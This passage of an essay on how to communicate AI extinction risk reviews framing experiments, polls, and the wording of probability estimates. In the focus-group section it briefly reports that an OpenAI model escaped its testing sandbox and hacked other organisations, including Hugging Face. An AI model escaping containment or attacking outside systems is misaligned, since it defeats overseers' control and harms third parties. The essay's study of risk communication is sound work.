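Making the threat seem closer may not help either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a comparison group saw no date. Seeing a date made people slightly more worried about technological unemployment on average, but hardly changed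 their views on retraining or a universal basic income.

Only the most distant date, 2060, raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than the nearer dates, though they did not measure this. People may likewise doubt a speaker who says that AI could kill everyone before the decade ends. But the experiment was about jobs, and people may find near dates easier to believe now than they did in March 2024.

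### Victims and real events

People respond more strongly to one person they can picture than to statistics. An experiment tested this on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, using short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another with statistics on the size of the problem. All the stories raised concern about AI, but the single-victim versions raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

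The most compelling story was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only one set in the future, since the others came from news reports. So a speaker can make a harm vivid before it has happened, although the experiment included no story about extinction and measured only concern. But vivid descriptions can lead people to neglect probability, as in Zeckhauser and Sunstein's arsenic study.

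A real event may persuade people more than a story does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. In the first round, in July, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

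Between the rounds, it emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during testing, and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the second round, in August, the script described this incident instead of citing the executives. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering. The incident had apparently already alarmed people in the industry. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

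The focus groups are weaker evidence than an experiment. Engagious did not assign scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Its report does not give the number of participants or any scores, so nobody outside the firm can judge what it means by a "sizable persuasive effect".

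*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports a similar result from a small randomised experiment. In it, 170 Americans read an article about either new platforms where AI programs talk to one another without people, or AI applications that serve people. Those who read about the AI-only platforms saw AI as more of a threat to human existence and were more anxious about AI in general. Heavy users of AI accounted for most of the effect, which goes against the idea that people who find AI useful will judge it safe.

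### The case for starting with present harms

The best argument for this strategy is that the same measure can reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction, and this is true whatever the ranking. For example, requiring companies to test a model before release can protect a teenager from a harmful chatbot and everyone from a dangerous superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues list independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection as measures that work the same way. They compare this with environmentalism, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

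A campaign that relies on present harms could win support for the same laws from people who disagree about extinction. Engagious found that its participants backed six policies, including government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Such a campaign also doesn't have to defend an extinction estimate, and it gives a frightened or unstable listener less reason to think that humanity is about to die.

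The strategy also meets a common objection. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk to explain why, they most often said that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of them agreed that it might pose other risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the strategy could stall at symbolic measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Public concern might then fade while the larger danger remained, as happened after the 1963 nuclear test ban.

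### The case for plain warnings

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but talks only about jobs, is hiding the main reason for her concern. Listeners who find out later may feel misled. Hoes and Gilardi also found that hearing about extinction did not make people care less about present harms, so she has one less reason to keep quiet.

The policies that address automation may also differ from those that reduce the risk of extinction. Battiston and colleagues offered participants nine responses to automation, including a higher minimum wage, a universal income, tax credits for innovation and a tax on robots. One was stricter regulation of AI, but most of the others would do nothing about a superintelligence. A movement that wins generous unemployment benefits has achieved something good, but it may not have lowered the risk of extinction.

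People who join because of other issues may also never come to care about extinction. A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI at first expected that they would, just as people who give up meat for the environment often come to accept the moral argument, but he changed his mind. When the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, nobody joined as a result. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. He concluded that extinction should be central to everything PauseAI does, even protests about narrower issues, and that recruits who came for other reasons would have pulled the organisation in the wrong direction.

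That is one organisation's experience, and artists may simply have wanted a campaign about art, but it is more direct evidence than anyone has for the opposite claim, that concern about jobs or children grows into concern about extinction. None of these studies tested that claim, which would require following people recruited on each issue for months or years to see what they came to believe and support.

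A message can also combine the two strategies. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then discussing the escaped model, catastrophe, and finally government action. This order seems sensible because listeners hear about extinction only after something they already believe and before something that could help. But Engagious did not compare it with any other order, so whether it works better than a plain warning is unknown.

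### Whether September 2026 changed the picture

In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three years of prominent extinction warnings had produced no mass mobilisation, and that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with them. They pointed out that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", and that when such searches rose in August 2025, searches about suicides linked to chatbots rose much more. Ten months after their paper, Coxon's post had 150 million views, which made the claim of incapacity look wrong.

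Reach also depended on who was speaking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, had received about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

In a poll after Coxon's post, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Polls like this don't show how much of the worry was new. Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The polling firm published that result one day after Coxon resigned, so most of those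 voters had probably answered before they heard of him.

Other views hardly changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll found at the end of September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, about the same as in March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI acting on its own, the danger Coxon had warned about. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

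Supporters of each strategy can cite the episode as evidence. It was a plain warning of extinction, and it reached far more people than any message about jobs or children in these studies. But by September the public was already angry about data centres and electricity bills, a present harm. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar, in an interview broadcast by Twin Cities PBS (2026), said the warning got so much attention because Coxon was leaving the industry, because his claims were so severe, and because AI systems had recently hacked other companies. The last reason fits what Engagious had found a few weeks earlier.

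The September episode is therefore evidence against the claim that extinction talk cannot reach the public, but not against the claim that it fails to mobilise people. Before the episode, few of the voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely put AI among their top two issues. If many more of them did so in later polls, month after month, that would be good evidence that plain warnings mobilise people. High concern alone would not be, because concern was already high.

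### Helplessness, distress and illegal acts

None of these studies recorded whether a message made people feel helpless, distressed them for more than a few minutes, or made them more willing to approve of illegal acts. The following measures came closest.

| Study | Closest measure of action | Closest measure of distress or helplessness |
|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Emotions while reading; belief that regulation works |
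| Hoes and Gilardi | Signing a petition, with no result in the main article | Feelings towards AI |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Choice of the message most likely to prompt action | None |
| Battiston and colleagues | Signing a real petition | Fear and anger about the petitions |
| Menon and Zhang | Support for policies | Worry about losing jobs |
| Harvard surveys | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority | None |
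| *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* | None | Anxiety about AI, straight after reading |
| Engagious | Support for policies | None |

Yet these are the effects that people argue about most. The Decoder reports that LeCun and another AI researcher, François Chollet, think predictions of doom lead people to believe that catastrophe is inevitable, become depressed and give up. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, says that alarming publicity from AI companies damages the mental health of tens of millions of people. These experiments can't confirm or refute either claim.

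Some results are indirect evidence against immediate fatalism. Roniger's fearful article raised support for a pause more than the others did, and people who think nothing can be done have little reason to support one. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85% after the talk. But people may lose hope only later, after they have tried something and failed, or after months without change.

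Researchers could easily measure helplessness by asking participants whether anything people do will change the outcome, then asking them again a month later. Approval of illegal acts is harder to study because few people will admit to it. If 5% of people who had read no warning approved of sabotaging AI companies, and 7% of those who had read one did, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as many as in Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment.

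## How to word an extinction estimate

The experiments on AI messages mostly varied the subject or the tone. None compared ways of stating the probability of extinction, so the evidence on wording comes from climate reports, medicine and official statistics.

### Words or a number

A speaker who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone may prefer to say that extinction is "unlikely" or that there is "a small chance" of it. Most people find words more natural than numbers for this, but listeners interpret the words in very different ways.

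The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors fixed meanings for probability terms. For example, "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, and "very likely" means a chance above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked almost 11,000 people, across 17 languages, to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. People in all 25 samples gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*).

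Some participants saw a numerical range beside every term, while the others had only the IPCC's conversion table. The ranges brought people's answers closer to the official meanings and to one another, but only about 40% of those who saw them gave a percentage that fitted the definition, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma in SciDev.Net. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some people may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answers. People reading about extinction could easily do the same.

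A 10% chance is especially awkward to put into words. The table draws on Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues' *Verbal probabilities* (2019), and a review of health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*.

| Who uses the term | Term that covers a 10% chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | "Unlikely" (0–33%) | Teigen |
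| NATO | "Unlikely" (10–40%) | Teigen |
| US intelligence agencies | "Very unlikely" (5–20%) | Wintle and colleagues |
| A proposed scale for medical risks | "High risk" (over 1%) | Teigen |
| Students and doctors | "Low risk" (5–10%) | Teigen |
| Participants in health studies | "Rare" (10% on average) | *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* |

"Possible" is worse still, because some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). The seriousness of an outcome can also affect which word a speaker picks. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found that weather forecasters in Southeast Asia tended to choose stronger likelihood terms when they expected worse damage.

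Wording also affects what people decide. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun told participants about Marianne, who was considering a controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly everyone advised her to try it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a chance of 30–35%. Among those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

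"A chance" and "some possibility" make people think of reasons why an event might happen, while "doubtful" makes them think of reasons why it might not. "A small chance" can do either, depending on whether the listener attends to the chance or to its smallness. So if two speakers both believe the risk is 10%, one could frighten an audience and the other could reassure it while stating the same facts.

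A number steers people less, but it still steers them. Teigen reports that when an outcome is bad, people mostly think of reasons why it will happen, even if the stated probability is below 30%. He suggests alternating between the chance that it happens and the chance that it doesn't. For example, an estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone could be followed by the 90% chance that it does not.

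### Whether the number is good enough to publish

A number can also look more reliable than it is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) accept extinction forecasting as an academic activity but think governments should not rely on it. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, by calculating from a theory, or by using her own judgement. Theory works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only their own judgement, which produces what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

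A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their extinction estimate is reliable, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Track records are also a poor test of how well someone estimates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

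That last argument matters for a dispute between 1% and one in a million, but much less for an estimate of 10%. If someone assigns a 10% chance to each of a hundred events that really have a 1% chance, about one will happen instead of the ten she expected, and people will notice. The lack of similar past cases is a much bigger problem for Hubinger's figure.

The best reply is that people who avoid numbers still have to judge the probability. A minister who calls the danger "speculative" and spends nothing on it is treating the probability as low without saying how low. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that governments do not worry much about alien invasion, which is a sensible judgement of probability made without a figure. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that stated probabilities let others track who predicts well. She discloses that she works for the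 forecasting site Metaculus.

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards, but people can check forecasts of smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. We might learn something about the larger losses from results on the smaller ones. The forecasters currently put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%.

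There is good reason to state a number, but that doesn't make the number right. Narayanan and Kapoor are also correct that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of an unexplained figure, so a speaker who gives an estimate should also give her main reason for it. One clear scenario may work better than a list. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* found that people judge an outcome less likely when they read several routes to it, each with its own probability, partly because a few readers misunderstand the figures.

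### Six additions to one sentence

The example starts as "There is a 10% chance AI kills everyone." Hubinger does not say in his remark what he assumes people will do, so the speaker here is an invented safety researcher. She thinks the chance is 14% if governments do nothing to slow AI development and 4% if they slow it down, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that they will slow it down. Her all-things-considered estimate is 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 4% = 10%.

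| Addition | Misreading it addresses | Support | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I research AI safety, and I think…" | The figure is a measurement | Partly experimental | 7 |
| "…by the end of 2036." | The danger is immediate, or has no date | Reasoned | 5 |
| "Some experts put it higher, and many put it below 1%." | Experts agree | Partly experimental | 11 |
| "My figure allows for a 40% chance that governments slow AI development down." | The figure ignores what people do | Reasoned | 13 |
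| "If they did, I would say 4%, and if they did not, 14%." | Nothing would help | Indirect, from other risks | 13 |
| "You can ask your representative whether they support a treaty, or join a group that campaigns lawfully for one." | I can do nothing, or I may do anything | Indirect for the action, reasoned for "lawfully" | 19 |

Saying "I think" before an extinction estimate is meant to make it sound less like a measurement. People treat "I am certain" and "it is certain" differently. In a study that Teigen describes, they would say that they were 70% certain someone would win a race but that it was 60% certain she would. A speaker who presents the estimate as her own may lose some trust, since people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". Mentioning a job in AI safety may make the estimate sound more like a measurement. Ball, in *We’re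 all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that people assume those who make the technology must know best. If the speaker has time, she can add what Hinton told the BBC, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

An end date such as "by the end of 2036" is harder to get wrong than "within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this phrase from Hubinger and then restates it as a chance of extinction by 2030. If the risk were equal every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four, so the restatement more than doubles the risk his estimate implies by 2030. An end date adds almost no length, though one that precise may suggest more knowledge than the speaker has.

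In the forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of specialists gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

Giving a numerical range with an estimate seems to have little effect on readers' trust, although communicators often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,122 people, who read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it stood alone and 4.31 when a range followed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust fell to 3.51 when people read only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Later experiments, including one on the BBC News website,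 also found that numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in twelve countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. A second study in Britain extended the result to predicted deaths. However, they also cite another team's experiment in which giving a range of predicted deaths did lower trust in scientists.

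These ranges described uncertainty about a single statistic. Saying that experts disagree is probably more damaging. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people trusted a scientist less when the person contradicting her was an expert in the same field than when he was not (5.83 against 6.54). The researcher should still report the disagreement and accept being somewhat less persuasive, because leaving it out would mislead people about something important.

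A one-sided range is a poor substitute for a specific estimate. Hubinger wrote ">10%", which could mean 11% or 60%. Teigen explains that listeners expect a value fairly close to the stated limit, because a speaker with a much higher value in mind would have named a higher limit. Someone who believes the risk is 25% should therefore say 25% rather than ">10%".

Stating both what an extinction estimate assumes and what would lower it lets a listener see that the outcome depends on what people do. It also adds three percentages, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that less numerate listeners often misread probabilities. Nobody has tested either addition on extinction estimates.

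Naming a remedy can also put listeners off, as Sandman describes in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*. When he campaigned for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, many people agreed that the arms race was dangerous but feared Soviet domination more. People who dislike a remedy have a motive to doubt the danger, so a listener who hates regulation may believe an extinction estimate of 10% until she hears a call for governments to act.

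It helps if the remedy has support from people the reader would not expect. Ronacher notes in *P(doom)* (2026) that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for pacing AI development in the days after Hubinger's remark, though Ronacher strongly disagreed with Amodei's essay on the subject.

Research on fear appeals in health and climate messages gives some support for telling listeners what they can do. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon's post suggested no action for the general public, and that other people then urged readers to call their legislators. But an open-ended duty can make people avoid the subject. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) admits that he resisted thinking about it partly because he feared the moral responsibilities it would bring. "You can ask"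 is therefore better than "you must act", although a warning that ends with a request sounds like a campaign.

The full version has 76 words, compared with eight in the version at the start. That length suits an interview, but not a headline or a social media post. If only one sentence will be used, it could be "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036, but 4% if governments slow it down." This has 23 words and still includes whose estimate it is, the date and the fact that people can change the outcome. Because the condition is in the same sentence as the number, a journalist is less likely to cut it, the way Semafor cut Christiano's.

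### Comparisons with driving and flying

Speakers often use a familiar risk to make a 10% chance of extinction vivid. For example, in a note introducing Winnerman's *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (2026), a colleague says the essay explains why we would never let a car on the road at such odds.

 

Comparing one risk with another sometimes helps people understand it. *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* found that after the Fukushima nuclear accident, comparing the cancer risk from radiation with the risk from smoking improved people's understanding without making them distrust the information. But *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that adding the risk from seasonal flu did not significantly change people's answers. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* warns that a comparison can backfire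 if people think it trivialises their concerns.

The researcher could compare her estimate with the risk of driving. About one person in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, according to the Atlantic article that Sandman discussed. Her 10% over ten years is roughly 1% a year, about a hundred times that risk. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it sets a count of actual deaths beside one person's degree of belief, which makes the belief seem more authoritative. A listener who shares the median superforecaster's view would put the extinction risk at about 0.005% a year, roughly half the risk of dying in a car crash.

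The aeroplane comparison is more vivid and more misleading. Aircraft engineers can base their odds on tests and past flights, but there is no comparable record for human extinction. A passenger can also refuse to board, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk of extinction. Once the plane is in the air, passengers can do nothing, which is how fatalists see AI. The comparison also assumes an answer to the policy question, since everyone agrees that a plane with those odds should not take off.

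Comparing estimates of the same kind is safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. A reader who already worries about nuclear war and pandemics can see from this that the same forecasters consider AI a greater risk than all other causes combined.

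### A legislator, a teenager and an activist group

The number should be the same for every audience, but the details around it can change. No experiment has tested the versions below.

A legislator needs to know the reasons for an estimate, the disagreement about it and how her decision would affect the risk. An estimate that a treaty would cut the risk to 4% is not much use to someone voting on a national bill. If the researcher thinks the bill would raise the chance of a slowdown from 40% to 50%, she should say that it lowers her estimate of the risk from 10% to 9%. One percentage point may sound small, so she should also say how many lives it represents.

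In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. One expert might be 10% certain of extinction and 90% certain of survival. Another might be 1% certain of extinction, 9% certain of survival and ignorant about the remaining 90%. Both could report a probability of 10%, because the second expert's evidence for and against extinction is in a ratio of 1 to 9. Only the second has a good reason to fund more research.

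If a frightened teenager asks about the risk, the researcher can give him one number instead of three conditional percentages. She might say: "I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. Many experts think it's much less likely, and a lot of people are working to prevent it. It isn't your job to fix this, but I can show you how to help if you'd like to." She could add that he should keep studying and making plans, since on her own estimate he will probably need them. This version leaves out her reasons and the treaty, which he can ask about later. She shouldn't tell him there is nothing to worry about, because he can look up what she has said elsewhere. If he can't sleep or stops going to school, he needs help with that whatever the true probability is.

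Members of an activist group have usually accepted the number already, so the danger is that they forget where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. In such a group, "I think 10%" can turn into "at least 10%" and then "we are probably going to die" without any new evidence. The speaker should keep the words "I think" and "many put it below 1%". The speaker should also say that no estimate makes it acceptable to threaten or hurt anyone, even though some members may feel accused. This should be presented as a moral limit, not as a tactical judgment that members could revise.

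### When framing becomes manipulation

Every wording emphasises something, so choosing a frame can't be wrong in itself. For example, a writer might put a numerical range beside "very unlikely" because it helps people understand the estimate better.

Sandman's advice about the risk communication seesaw is a harder case. He says people who are torn about a risk tend to dwell on whichever side the speaker neglects. If they are less alarmed than the speaker wants, he advises saying, "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is", and letting them object that it is still awful. Both halves of the sentence are true, but the speaker stresses how unlikely the risk is in order to make the audience more alarmed.

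One test is whether the wording would still work if the speaker explained why she chose it. A numerical range beside a word such as "unlikely" passes easily, but the seesaw fails because it stops working once people hear the explanation. Sandman, who has advised companies and campaigners for decades, thinks such influence can be legitimate, though he calls the view that only neutral information is ethical "defensible".

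A second test is whether the listener ends up believing something the speaker thinks is false. If a researcher expects that some of the futures in which humanity survives will be terrible, "There is a 90% chance we'll be fine" fails this test, while "There is a 90% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone" passes.

Changing the number to manage the audience fails both tests. If the researcher thinks the risk is 10% but says 5% in public because she fears causing panic, a legislator who believes her will value removing the danger half as much as she does. If she says 20% because people ignore anything lower, she has decided that the stakes are high enough to excuse deceiving people, which is a mild form of the reasoning fanatics use to excuse worse things.

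Listeners also learn to correct for speakers who understate or exaggerate a risk. Doctors sometimes say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they mean "probably", and patients often see through it, according to Teigen. Patients who don't are misled, and a doctor who does mean "possibly" can no longer say so clearly. If people came to believe that AI researchers adjust their estimates for effect, a researcher who meant 10% would find it just as hard to get that across.

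People sometimes skew their estimates unintentionally. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a common scoring rule penalizes forecasters far more for underestimating a rare event than for overestimating it, which gives anyone with a vague opinion a reason to estimate high. A speaker can guard against this and against pressure from her audience by writing down her estimate and her reasons before she knows who will be listening.

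Someone asked for an estimate may have no stable number. She can then say "somewhere between 3% and 30%", or say that she doesn't know but is worried enough to want the work slowed down. It would be dishonest to invent a precise figure because interviewers like one.
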